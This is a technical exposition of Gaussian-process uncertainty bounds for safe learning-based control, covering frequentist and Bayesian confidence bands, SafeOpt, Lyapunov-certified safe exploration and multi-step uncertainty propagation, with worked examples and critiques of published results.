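Explicit formulas give L_μ and ω from the kernel and the data. L_g may come from physics; otherwise, it can be derived from the prior. When the kernel is smooth enough, the slope of a GP draw is also a GP, and known results on the maximum of a GP bound how steep a draw is likely to be. This gives an L_g that holds with probability 1 − δ′, which lowers the probability of the overall guarantee to 1 − δ − δ′.

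Consider again ten far-apart measurements with s = 0.1, on a one-dimensional domain forty length-scales long, with a grid of a million points and a total failure probability of 0.01 split equally between δ and δ′. Then β is 6.2, compared with 17.4 for the determinant form with B = 10, and the band's half-width at a measured input is 0.72 instead of 1.7. The formula for L_g is very loose, giving about 220 for functions whose typical slope is 1, but τ is so small that this adds only 0.004 to the half-width. The grid spacing also has little effect, since making the grid a hundred times finer raises β to 6.9 and changes the half-width from 0.72 to 0.70.

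The narrower band assumes that g is a draw from the GP prior with exactly the kernel and hyperparameters used in the regression, and that the noise is independent and Gaussian with known variance. The engineer then needs neither B nor the information gain, which Lederer and colleagues describe as very difficult to calculate. The controller may also choose its measurements using earlier data, because that choice does not alter the posterior. However, the theorem covers a single data set, so if the controller keeps refitting its model, the guarantee needs a further union bound over the refits.

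Draws from a Gaussian process prior with the squared exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable with probability one, as derived in the review *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025). The prior gives some probability to functions close to any chosen continuous function, but zero probability to functions with a kink. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore overstate the case when they say that the sample functions make up the whole space of continuous functions. They use this claim to argue that assuming a draw from the prior is weaker than assuming a norm bound. Hadji and Szabó's peaked function is continuous but has a kink, so the Bayesian bound gives no guarantee for it.

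### Why a draw from the prior lies outside the kernel's own space

For the usual kernels, no choice of B makes the norm bound hold for, say, 99 per cent of draws from the prior, so the bound can't be treated as a stricter version of the prior.

On a bounded domain, one can write a draw from the GP as an infinite sum

g = Z₁e₁ + Z₂e₂ + Z₃e₃ + …

where the Zᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1, and the eᵢ are fixed functions that are orthonormal in the RKHS (each has norm 1, and the inner product of any two is zero). A function α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … has squared norm α₁² + α₂² + …, so the first m terms of the draw have squared norm Z₁² + … + Zₘ². Each square averages 1. The norm is therefore about 10 after 100 terms and about 100 after 10,000, and it grows without limit. The draw has infinite norm, which means that it is not in the space.

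This is a case of the zero-one law that Driscoll proved in 1973. The probability that a GP draw belongs to a given RKHS is either zero or one. Draws lie in the kernel's own RKHS only if that space has finitely many dimensions, a result that Steinwart (2024), in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?*, attributes to Parzen, Kallianpur and LePage. The robot with a single unknown number meets this condition because its space has one dimension. The norm is |g|, and B = 3 covers 99.7 per cent of the prior.

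With an infinite-dimensional kernel, the set of all functions that a frequentist band covers has prior probability zero. A Bayesian guarantee of 99 per cent is an average over the prior, so it could hold even if the certificate failed for every function in that set. Conversely, the frequentist theorem applies to a draw from the prior with probability zero, however large a B the engineer picks.

The gap in smoothness can be small. With a Matérn kernel on d inputs, draws are less smooth than the functions in the RKHS by d/2 derivatives, so they belong to the RKHS of any rougher Matérn kernel whose smoothness parameter is below ν − d/2. For a pendulum with d = 3, draws with ν = 5/2 lie in the RKHS for any parameter below 1. An engineer who believes the prior could run the frequentist regression with this rougher kernel, but would then have to find a B for it. Draws from the squared exponential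 prior fall just outside the RKHS of their own kernel and are very similar to the functions in it.

Both readings nevertheless use the same σ. The review proves that for any linear quantity computed from a function, such as its value at a point, the quantity's root mean square over GP draws equals its largest absolute value over all functions with norm at most 1. The prediction error from noise-free data is such a quantity, so σ is both the root-mean-square error for a GP draw and the largest error for a function with norm at most 1. Because both kinds of band take the form μ ± βσ, it is easy to pair the β of one reading with the assumptions of the other.

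### One state, every state, every time

A probability may also refer to one state, to all states at once, or to all states at all times. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) combine a learning controller with a filter that corrects unsafe inputs. They write that an interval of two standard deviations gives 95 per cent confidence, which is true under the GP model at a single state. In their safety lemma, they conclude that the system stays within the safe set with the same probability, which requires the interval to hold at every state the system visits.

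In *Learning-Based Safety-Stability-Driven Control for Safety-Critical Systems under Model Uncertainties*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2020) take the same step and also mix the two readings. They assume that the model error has a bounded RKHS norm, but then state that two and three standard deviations give 95.5 and 99.7 per cent confidence. Those percentages are for a Gaussian variable, whereas the bounded-norm assumption treats the error as a fixed function. Their proof then uses the interval for all states at once.

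The size of the error depends on how much of the state space the intervals must hold over. If g is drawn from the prior and 100 states are far enough apart that their prediction errors are independent, the chance that all 100 intervals hold is 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent, with two standard deviations, and about 76 per cent with three. Cheng and colleagues' method kept their simulated systems safe throughout learning, so the controller may be sound, but the stated 95 per cent does not follow from the argument.

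Reviews can repeat this confusion. Scampicchio and colleagues present the uniform bounds from the bandit literature as probability statements under the GP posterior, while noting that the bounds depend on the RKHS norm. But a posterior of this kind assigns probability zero to the set of functions with finite RKHS norm. The band may well be valid in the Bayesian sense too, since a β of 17 exceeds the 6 that the grid argument requires, but that would need a separate proof.

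A safety certificate must account for process noise separately, because the noise is drawn anew at every step, whereas whether the true dynamics lie in the band is fixed for the robot's whole life. If the noise stays within known limits, the controller can allow for the worst case, and the only remaining source of failure is that the true dynamics lie outside the band, which has probability at most δ. If the noise is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, even a perfect model leaves some chance p of a violation at each step. With p = 0.001 and independent steps, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is 63 per cent.

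If the controller keeps the per-step risk at or below p whenever g is inside the band, the total risk over T steps is at most δ + Tp. For δ = 0.01, p = 10⁻⁶ and T = 10,000, the bound is 2 per cent, half from uncertainty about g given the data and half from process noise during operation. A certificate that includes only p or only δ omits one source of risk. Finite models represent the two sources separately, with transition probabilities for the process noise and intervals around those probabilities for the uncertainty about g.

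### Before and after the data

The frequentist 1 − δ is the probability, before anyone collects the data, that the procedure will produce a band containing g. Once the data are in, the band either contains g or does not, and sometimes the engineer can tell which. Suppose physics limits the single-number robot's error, g, to between −5 and 5, and the measurement is 9. The interval 9 ± 1.96 runs from about 7 to 11, so it cannot contain g, even though the procedure succeeds in 95 per cent of reruns.

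A Bayesian posterior describes g given the data actually seen, which is usually what an engineer wants to know before switching the robot on, but it depends just as much on the prior. With the same reading of 9, the posterior interval is 4.5 ± 1.39, as wide as for a reading of 0. Under the prior, a reading that extreme would occur less than once in a billion trials, so the engineer should conclude that the prior is wrong, but the interval doesn't indicate this.

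Lederer and colleagues' band combines two kinds of probability when L_g comes from the prior. The δ part of the guarantee holds for the observed data, and the δ′ part holds on average over all the data that might have arisen.

### The case for each reading

For someone standing next to a particular robot, the frequentist reading gives the more relevant guarantee. It holds for every function that satisfies the norm bound, including the one for which the method works worst, whereas a Bayesian probability averages over functions and can be high even if the band nearly always fails for that robot. Fiedler and colleagues reject the Bayesian bound of Lederer and colleagues for safe optimisation because the function there is fixed and only the data are random. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments with β = 2, the failure rate varied enormously from one function to the next. An engineer can also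 test the noise assumption by repeating a measurement many times, but cannot draw a second g for the same machine to test the prior.

The weakness of the frequentist band is that it requires B, a bound on the unknown function's RKHS norm. Lederer and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that a suitable B can be difficult to find even when the function is known. The band is also much wider than the Bayesian one, which can leave a controller unable to certify anything. An engineer can compute the Bayesian band directly, but its stated probability is most convincing when the prior describes a real population. A manufacturer whose robots differ through tolerances and payloads could estimate the prior from the robots already built, and the 99 per cent would then be a forecast about the production line. In most of the control literature, the prior has no such basis. The engineer picks a convenient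 kernel and fits its hyperparameters to the same data that the posterior then uses, so there is little reason to expect the average over this prior to match any real frequency.

On balance, the frequentist reading is the better default for certifying a single machine, provided there is some evidence for B, though not necessarily certainty. If the engineer is 98 per cent sure that ‖g‖ ≤ B and sets δ = 0.01, the overall probability that the band fails is at most 3 per cent. This bound is Bayesian because it includes a degree of belief about g, but it does not need a GP prior. Reducing δ to 0.0001 would only lower the bound to 2.01 per cent, so better evidence for B would help far more than reducing δ further.

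## How can a system explore without leaving the region it can certify?

A controller needs new data to narrow its confidence band, but it may visit only states that the current band certifies. Safe exploration methods therefore start in a small region known to be safe, take measurements there, use the narrower band to certify a slightly larger region, and repeat.

### SafeOpt

This pattern comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015). SafeOpt tunes a system by trial and error. An engineer has a finite list of controller settings, such as pairs of feedback gains, and each trial runs the machine with one setting and returns a noisy score. A setting is unsafe if its true score is below a threshold. SafeOpt aims to find the best setting without ever trying an unsafe one.

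The GP in SafeOpt models the score as a function of the settings. It does not model the dynamics, and a trial does not affect the state in which the next one starts. SafeOpt assumes that the score function has a bounded RKHS norm and a known Lipschitz constant L, and that the engineer knows at least one safe setting before the first trial.

After every trial, SafeOpt updates the band and computes three sets:

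- The safe set. A new setting joins if some setting already in the set has a lower band edge that stays at or above the threshold after subtracting L times the distance between the two.
- The expanders. These are the safe settings at which a score as high as the upper band edge would add at least one new setting to the safe set.
- The maximisers. These are the safe settings whose upper edge is at least as high as the best lower edge in the safe set, so any of them might be the optimum.

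The next trial uses the expander or maximiser with the widest band. Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 2, and the band at some safe setting runs from 0.6 to 1.0. The lower edge certifies every setting within 0.3 of it. Given the upper edge, better data could certify settings up to 0.5 away, so the safe setting is an expander if an uncertified setting lies 0.4 away.

SafeOpt needs expanders because the settings at the edge of the safe set often have poor scores. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid of settings, against a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting whose confidence interval has the highest upper edge. Both methods rarely tried an unsafe setting, but the simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it never measured the low-scoring settings near the boundary. They also replayed recorded data on electrical stimulation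 of the spinal cord in injured rats, where a bad electrode configuration can be painful. The unconstrained algorithm GP-UCB soon chose unsafe configurations, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the region it could reach.

A method of this kind that can learn scores only to an accuracy ε can add only settings close enough to known safe ones, so it cannot reach a better setting on the far side of a wide unsafe gap. The SafeOpt theorem therefore guarantees a result close to the best reachable setting. With probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, including the first, and after enough trials the recommended setting scores within ε of the best reachable one. The number of trials required can be very large. For a fully reachable 50 × 50 grid with ε = 0.1 and noise of at most 0.1, the formula requires about 430,000 × β²γ trials, whereas the simulations ran for 100.

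Sui and colleagues noted that one can drop L and certify a setting whenever its own lower confidence bound is above the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also relies on the GP posterior alone. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding in every direction, including those already known to be suboptimal, and expands only towards settings that could still be the best. In practice, the choice of β has been a bigger problem for safety. Fiedler and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a heuristic β and so lost the guarantee.

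### A certificate for the dynamics

Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the same idea to the dynamics themselves. This is harder because every input moves the system to a new state, and the system must be able to stay safe from there indefinitely. They reduce this requirement to a one-step test with a Lyapunov function v, an energy-like function that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. A level set of v contains all the states with v(x) ≤ c for some number c. If one step under the controller π lowers v from every state in the level set except the target, the system can never leave the set, and it converges to the target. Such a set is called a region of attraction.

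Every state in the level set has to pass the test. If a state passes but the state it leads to does not, v may rise at the following step.

The full dynamics are f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u). The next value of v depends on the unknown g, but the confidence band bounds it. The true next state is within βσ of the predicted one (with σ summed over the state components). If v has Lipschitz constant L_v, the next value of v is within L_v βσ of its value at the predicted state. The test uses the upper end of this range, so a state passes only if v decreases for every dynamics function in the band.

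A computer can check only finitely many states. Theorem 2 of the paper therefore uses a grid in which every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes x by at most τ and the input π(x) by at most L_π τ, where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the controller. The next state then changes by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and its value of v by at most L_v L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The current value v(x) changes by at most L_v τ. It is therefore enough that at every grid point in the level set

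(upper bound on the next v) < v(x) − Lτ, where L = L_v L_f(1 + L_π) + L_v.

If this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, v falls at every state in the level set, including those between the grid points. The certified region is the largest level set whose grid points all pass.

To learn more, the system must sometimes try inputs other than π(x). An exploratory input must keep the next state inside the certified region for every function in the band, but it need not lower v, because π can bring the system back from anywhere in that region. Among all the state–input pairs that satisfy this condition, the algorithm picks the one with the widest range of possible values for the next v, drives the system to that state, applies the input and adds the measurement to the GP. It then improves the controller, recomputes the certified region and repeats the process. If the new controller has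 a smaller certified region, the engineer can go back to the old controller.

### One loop in one dimension

Consider a system with one state and a target at zero:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + g(xₜ)

The backup controller applies u = −0.5x, so the physics model predicts that the distance to the target halves at each step. Let v(x) = |x|. The GP has the same settings as in the earlier one-point example (a = 1, ℓ = 1, s = 0.1), with β = 2 for illustration. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then L_f = 2 and L = 1 × 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4. With τ = 0.01, the margin Lτ is 0.04. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose every measured error is zero, so the posterior mean is zero everywhere. A grid point x then passes if

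0.5|x| + 2σ(x) < |x| − 0.04.

The test cannot pass very close to the target, because |x| is smaller than the margin there. The engineer must supply an initial region where the backup controller is already known to work, which here is all states within 1 of the target. There is also one measurement at x = 0.

At x = 1.02, just outside the initial region, σ is 0.81 and the next state could be 2.1 from the target, so the test fails. Within the region, uncertainty is highest at the two ends, x = 1 and x = −1. The system goes to x = 1, applies the backup input and measures the error. This narrows the band around x = 1 but hardly changes it around x = −1. The certified region is a level set of |x|, so it must be symmetric, and it grows only after a measurement at x = −1. At x = 1.4, the next state is now at most 0.70 + 0.62 = 1.32 from the target, below the limit of 1.36. At x = 1.6, the bound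 is 1.72 and the limit is 1.56, so the test fails.

| Measurements so far | Certified distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (supplied by the engineer) |
| 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 and −1 | about 1.4 |
| 0, 1, −1, 1.4 and −1.4 | about 2.2 |

With the certified distance at 1.4, the system could also try other inputs at x = 1.4. Any input is allowed if the physics model predicts a next state within 0.78 of the target, because an error of 0.62 would still leave the system inside the region. In this example, the controller would learn nothing new from these inputs because g does not depend on u, but in most systems it would learn something.

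The system's true dynamics can limit how far the certified region grows. If the true error at x = 2.5 were 1.25 or more, the backup controller would not reduce the distance from there, and no amount of data could certify that state without a better controller.

### From two dimensions to four

The one-dimensional grid needs about 300 points to cover all the states within 3 of the target. notebook.community's *inverted pendulum*, a code example that computes a region of attraction, uses a spacing of 0.002 on a square with sides of length 1. The grid has to be this fine because the theoretical Lipschitz constant is conservative. The pendulum has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, so its grid has 500 × 500 = 250,000 points. A system with four state variables, such as a cart balancing a pole, would need 500⁴ points at the same spacing, or 62.5 billion. A computer that checks a million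 points per second would take a quarter of a second for the pendulum and about 17 hours for the cart and pole, and it must repeat the check whenever the controller or the band changes.

Even this count is too low, because Theorem 2 uses the sum of the distances along each coordinate. Keeping τ the same in four dimensions therefore also requires halving the spacing, which raises the count to a trillion.

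### What Theorem 4 guarantees

The paper's Theorem 4 gives the exploration guarantee. Under the assumptions behind the frequentist band, and with β set accordingly, three statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The certified region is always inside the current controller's true region of attraction. Every pair the algorithm classifies as safe leads to a state from which that controller can recover. After a finite number of measurements, the set of safe pairs includes everything that any method could certify from the same starting point with the dynamics known only to accuracy ε.

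The first two statements cover safety and hold for any choice of measurements within the safe pairs. The third concerns eventual exploration and has the same weakness as the SafeOpt theorem, since the required number of measurements grows with the number of grid pairs that could ever be certified. It also assumes an idealised algorithm that finds the controller with the largest certifiable region, and finding that controller is intractable. Berkenkamp and colleagues' practical version instead improves the controller by gradient descent, and it keeps the safety guarantee but loses the exploration guarantee.

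### The pendulum experiment

The only test in the paper is a simulated inverted pendulum. Its motor is too weak to bring the pendulum back upright once it leans beyond a certain angle. The prior model was a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction, so the initial controller pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably and was still inside the true safe region of the optimised policy. The optimised policy also controlled the pendulum much better than the initial one, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

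Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 for this run because they considered the theoretical band too conservative. They state that this gives a high-probability decrease condition for each state separately rather than for all states jointly. The theorem's 1 − δ probability therefore does not apply to the experiment. They also replaced the global Lipschitz constant of v with local ones, which greatly speeds up exploration and, by their account, leaves the guarantee intact. The experiment shows that the loop can work on a two-dimensional problem with little data, but it covers only one simulated system, so it gives little evidence about how often the method would fail.

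### Objections and later replies

The method needs a safe controller and a Lyapunov function to start. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the initial safe policy or set as a practical bottleneck of this line of work, along with conservative Lipschitz bounds and grids, and the difficulty of scaling GPs to many dimensions. Berkenkamp and colleagues took their Lyapunov function v from the cost function of the learning problem. One reviewer of their paper objected that this equates cost with risk, making it hard to describe tasks where the most rewarding states are close to the most dangerous ones.

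A poorly chosen v also limits what the method can certify. The level sets of a quadratic v are ellipsoids, and if the true safe region has another shape, the largest ellipsoid inside it leaves out many safe states. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, therefore learn v as a neural network that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever its weights. The training algorithm simulates the system from states just outside the current level set, labels them by whether they return, and reshapes v to include those that do. The labels only guide the training, and the decrease test still determines which states count as safe. On a simulated pendulum, this adapted the certified region to the shape of the true safe region, though the test ran on a grid.

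*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* presents a method that requires less design work. Its linear model comes with a standard stabilising controller and a quadratic v. At each step, the controller solves a small optimisation problem to find an input that lowers v for every error in the band at the current state, so it needs no grid while running. In a two-dimensional simulation, the certified set grew by 27.7 per cent over twelve rounds, and the system stayed within all state and input limits. In a simulated process with three connected water tanks, the levels also stayed within their limits. Without the safety layer, one level briefly fell to 44.8 per cent, below the minimum of 45.

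The certificate may not have been responsible for the clean record. During the first three rounds of the two-dimensional test, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained only 37 per cent of the test points, so the system was already relying on a band that was wrong. The optimisation can also relax the safety condition, with a penalty, when no input satisfies it, and the theorem does not cover those steps. The proof also assumes that the system cannot leave the set of all states that pass the one-step test, but a falling v guarantees this only for a level set in which every state passes.

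Another objection is that the theory of Berkenkamp and colleagues assumes the system can be driven to any chosen state in the certified region. A second reviewer pointed out that one cannot just "sample" states and actions in reinforcement learning and may have to plan several steps ahead to reach an informative state. For example, a car has to accelerate to 30 metres per second and reach a bend before its grip under those conditions can be measured, and its backup controller only steers it back to the target state.

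*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts exploration to the set of states that the system can safely reach and return from. It also reuses SafeOpt's expanders, redefined as a region around the boundary of this set, so the system can ignore much of the interior. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) extends the approach to unknown dynamics, where the system must collect data by moving under those dynamics, and bounds the total exploration time. Predictive controllers can also include safe exploration in their planning. Jagdt and colleagues do this by choosing safe trajectories along which the summed σ is large.

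Other recent methods still need a way to reset the system. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) assumes no prior model. As in SafeOpt, the algorithm chooses among parameterised controls, but it learns how the state is distributed over time under each one, how likely the state is to be safe, and how likely the system is to end where a reset is possible. It needs one control known to be safe and one known to permit a reset. It also needs many runs of each control, in theory up to roughly the cube of the number of controls tried. The guarantee limits the probability of being unsafe at each moment, not over a whole run.

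In their simulation of a particle moving in a plane, caution made the predicted safety probability much less accurate over the whole range of controls. After 1,000 rounds, its mean squared error was 0.70 with a 10 per cent limit and 0.002 with no limit. The large error probably comes from controls that the algorithm never approached, for which the regression defaults to a safety probability near zero. Such errors make the method reject safe controls, which is inefficient but not dangerous.

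In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) study how far safe exploration can go in principle. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each state and input, and they compute the largest zone in which the system can stay safe under any dynamics the model allows. Because the dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant, data from this zone also rule out some of the possible transitions outside it. A more accurate model gives a larger zone, so they alternate between updating the model and the zone until neither changes. Exploration has then reached its limit under the given assumptions. They also prove that some continuity assumption is necessary, since without one, data from inside the zone could not improve the model outside it.

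Computing everything the data imply is NP-hard, so the practical algorithm rules out only the transitions it can exclude quickly. On simulated control tasks, the algorithm broke no constraints and converged within a few rounds. However, the method assumes a deterministic system that can be started in any state, so it does not resolve the reviewer's objection.

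## How does model uncertainty grow over many prediction steps?

A Lyapunov test needs to predict only the next state, but a controller that plans a lane change has to predict several seconds of driving, which may take fifty steps. A GP model predicts one step at a time. From a known state, it gives a Gaussian distribution for the next state. The second step is harder because its starting point is now uncertain, and the exact prediction is an average over every state the system might have reached:

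p(x₂) = ∫ p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₁) dx₁

The mean and variance of the GP's prediction both vary nonlinearly with x₁, so p(x₂) is not Gaussian and generally has no closed form. Scampicchio and colleagues list propagating this uncertainty as one of the three main challenges for predictive control with GPs.

### Two Gaussian approximations

Most methods replace the true distribution with a Gaussian after every step and feed that Gaussian into the next prediction. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) compares two ways of doing this in PILCO, a learning method that predicts the cost of a whole run and adjusts the controller's parameters to reduce it.

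Linearisation replaces the GP's mean function with its tangent at the centre m of the current distribution. If the state has one dimension and variance v, the predicted error g has

mean μ(m) and variance μ′(m)²v + σ²(m).

This keeps the mean function's slope and the uncertainty at the centre, but discards the mean function's curvature and any change in σ away from the centre.

Moment matching instead calculates the exact mean and variance of the prediction for a Gaussian input x:

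mean E[μ(x)] and variance E[σ²(x)] + Var[μ(x)].

With the squared exponential kernel, the mean and covariance of the prediction for a Gaussian-distributed input have closed forms because the kernel also has the shape of a Gaussian. Moment matching keeps only this mean and covariance, so it loses other features of the distribution, such as the two separate peaks for a pendulum that might fall to either side.

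Linearisation and moment matching can give very different predictions, as in the earlier one-point example with a measured error of 0.5 at zero. Suppose the state is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Linearisation predicts an error of 0.495 with a standard deviation of 0.10, because the tangent is flat at zero and σ is smallest there. Moment matching predicts an error of 0.443 with a standard deviation of 0.44, because the state may well be some distance from the measurement, where σ is larger.

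Deisenroth and colleagues found that linearisation was five to ten times faster than moment matching but led to less reliable learning. On a simulated task in which a cart has to swing up a pole, PILCO succeeded in about 95 per cent of test runs with moment matching and 83 per cent with linearisation. On a double pendulum, the figures were about 95 and 80 per cent. They attribute the difference largely to the fact that linearisation underestimates the variance, an error that often gets worse over a longer horizon. When they ignored the model uncertainty and used only the posterior mean, PILCO never learned the cart task.

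Moment matching can also be badly overconfident when the true distribution is far from Gaussian. In *Safety Guarantees for Iterative Predictions with Gaussian Processes*, Polymenakos, Laurenti and colleagues (2019) trained a GP on a system in which states between −1 and 1 soon approach zero (each x moves to x⁴, keeping its sign) and all other states stay where they are. If the starting state has mean 0 and variance 0.6, about 20 per cent of trajectories start outside this range and never move, yet moment matching predicts a variance that shrinks almost to zero. This happens because each new Gaussian puts some of the stationary trajectories' probability back between −1 and 1, where the next prediction moves it towards zero.

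### Errors that persist from step to step

PILCO has another weakness, which Deisenroth and colleagues acknowledge: it treats model uncertainty as noise. Each prediction uses a new random error, although the real error g is one fixed function. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, isolate the consequences in a system with one state,

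x′ = 0.95x + θ,

where x′ is the next state and θ is an unknown offset. If θ is fixed, it pushes the state in the same direction at every step until the state settles at θ/(1 − 0.95) = 20θ. If the simulation redraws θ at each step, the pushes partly cancel out. The table gives the standard deviation of the state, starting from zero, in multiples of the standard deviation of θ and without process noise.

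| Steps | θ fixed | θ redrawn at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 3.2 |
| Long run | 20 | 3.2 |

The two predictions agree after one step, but in the long run the independence assumption makes the spread more than six times too small. The missing part is a covariance. If θ has variance 1, the variance V of the state changes according to

Vₖ₊₁ = 0.95²Vₖ + 1 + 2 × 0.95 × Cov(xₖ, θ).

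A positive θ pushes the state upwards at every step, so its covariance with the state is positive and approaches 20. In the long run, the last two terms add 1 + 38 = 39 at each step. A method that assumes independence leaves out the covariance term, which is the 38.

The band μ ± βσ does not show whether model error behaves like a fixed offset or like fresh noise at each step. Hewing and colleagues compare two GPs that have the same mean and σ at every state. The one with a length-scale of 10 behaves like a fixed offset, and the one with a length-scale of 0.1 behaves like fresh noise. They differ in the kernel values between different states, which a one-step prediction doesn't use.

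Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, found that the standard moment-matching formulas omit the same covariance. They studied the system ẋ = −ax + B, where B is an unknown constant, and predicted it in time steps of length h. Under the independence assumption, the predicted long-run variance is ah/(2 − ah) times its true value. For ah = 0.05 this ratio is 1/39, so the standard deviation is too small by a factor of √39 ≈ 6.2, which matches the table. Halving the step lowers the ratio to 1/79, so a shorter step makes the predicted uncertainty less accurate, even though it normally makes a simulation more accurate.

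In other systems, the independence assumption makes the spread too large. With x′ = −0.95x + θ, a fixed offset largely cancels its own earlier effect, and the state settles at 0.51θ. Redrawing θ at each step still gives a standard deviation of 3.2. Deisenroth and colleagues note that, apart from this assumption, moment matching is typically conservative, which might offset part of an underestimate. In these linear examples, however, moment matching is exact except for the missing covariance, so it doesn't offset the error.

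### Simulating one function at a time

A correct simulation has to use the same function throughout a run. No computer can store an arbitrary function at infinitely many inputs, but the simulation only needs its values along the trajectory. Hewing and colleagues describe how to generate these values as the simulation proceeds:

1. Draw the next state from the GP's prediction at the current state.
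2. Add this transition to the data, as if the engineer had measured it.
3. Condition the GP on the enlarged data set and predict from the new state.

If the simulated trajectory returns to an earlier state, the GP now predicts nearly the same error as before (exactly the same if there is no noise). Repeated runs give samples from the exact distribution of trajectories under the GP, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. A faster alternative is to draw an approximate function made of finitely many basis functions, such as cosines, and simulate it directly. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Ten basis functions were enough for almost identical results in the simple examples tested, though complex problems typically need hundreds or thousands.

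Sampling may still be too slow for a controller that replans many times a second, so Hewing and colleagues also correct the linearisation method. They compute the mean trajectory first and then approximate the covariance of all the predicted states together as

A(K + Q)Aᵀ.

Here K contains the GP's covariances between the errors at different points on the mean trajectory, Q contains the noise variances, and A describes how an error at one step affects each later state. The usual method zeroes the entries of K that link different steps. If the model error is a fixed offset, all entries of K are equal, and the corrected formula gives the right long-run spread of 20. Its computation grows with the square of the horizon instead of linearly.

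The correction is almost perfect for an unknown offset but fails for an unknown gain, x′ = (0.95 + θ)x + w. The mean trajectory approaches zero, where the gain has no effect, so the formula adds almost no model uncertainty. But if θ is above 0.05, the real system keeps moving away from zero. A linearisation around the mean trajectory misses this because it does not evaluate the model at the states such a system would reach.

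### A tube for draws from the Gaussian process

A safety proof needs a region that contains the true trajectory, and neither an approximate distribution nor a finite number of simulated runs provides one. Polymenakos and colleagues construct such a region as a tube around a predicted trajectory. Let Kₜ be the half-width of the tube at step t. They choose Kₜ₊₁ large enough that, with high probability, the unknown dynamics take every state in the current cross-section into the next one. If this fails with probability at most qₜ, and the trajectory is already outside the tube with probability at most pₜ, their theorem gives

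pₜ₊₁ ≤ pₜ + qₜ(1 − pₜ).

Hewing and colleagues list this work among the analyses that assume independence. The proof uses this assumption in one place, the factor (1 − pₜ), which is justified only if being inside the tube gives no information about the dynamics. It may give some, because the same function produced the trajectory up to that point. The union bound gives pₜ₊₁ ≤ pₜ + qₜ without assuming independence. With pₜ = 0.04 and qₜ = 0.01, this raises the bound from 0.0496 to 0.05. The tube itself hardly depends on independence because it covers every state in the cross-section and does not rely on errors cancelling out.

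The union bound also strengthens the published corollary, which limits the failure probability only at each time step separately. Adding up all the qₜ shows that a tube computed for a 10 per cent failure probability per step has a less than 11 per cent probability of failing to contain the whole trajectory.

The more serious restriction is that the guarantee is Bayesian and assumes the true dynamics are a draw from the GP with the right hyperparameters. The method also searches each cross-section for the extremes of μ and σ, and in the worst case the computation time grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

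Polymenakos and colleagues tested the tube on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They trained the GP on 500 random actions and computed 90 per cent bounds for a sequence of five actions. The half-widths for position and velocity both started at 0.020 and grew to 0.225 and 0.595 respectively. Of 1,000 trajectories from the actual simulator, 91.6 per cent stayed within the bounds. The bounds were therefore not very loose in this test, but a thirtyfold increase in the velocity half-width over five steps would make long plans difficult.

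### Ellipsoids and the worst case at every step

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, start from the frequentist confidence band instead. They assume a deterministic system and compute a sequence of reachable sets, each guaranteed to contain the state at one future step if g lies in the band. The sets are ellipsoids because a linear map always turns one ellipsoid into another. Each prediction step has four parts:

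1. Linearise the physics model h at the centre of the current ellipsoid and apply this linear map to the whole ellipsoid.
2. Shift the result by the GP's mean μ at the centre.
3. Calculate a margin for everything the first two parts leave out. If r is the largest distance from the centre to the edge, the margin for each state component is βσ + L_g r + ½Mr², where σ is the uncertainty at the centre, L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g and M limits how fast the slope of h can change.
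4. Enclose the box of margins in a second ellipsoid, and enclose the sum of the two ellipsoids in a third, which is the set for the next step.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every set contains the true state if the sets stay within the state limits. The failure probability does not add up over the steps, because the only random event is whether the band contains g.

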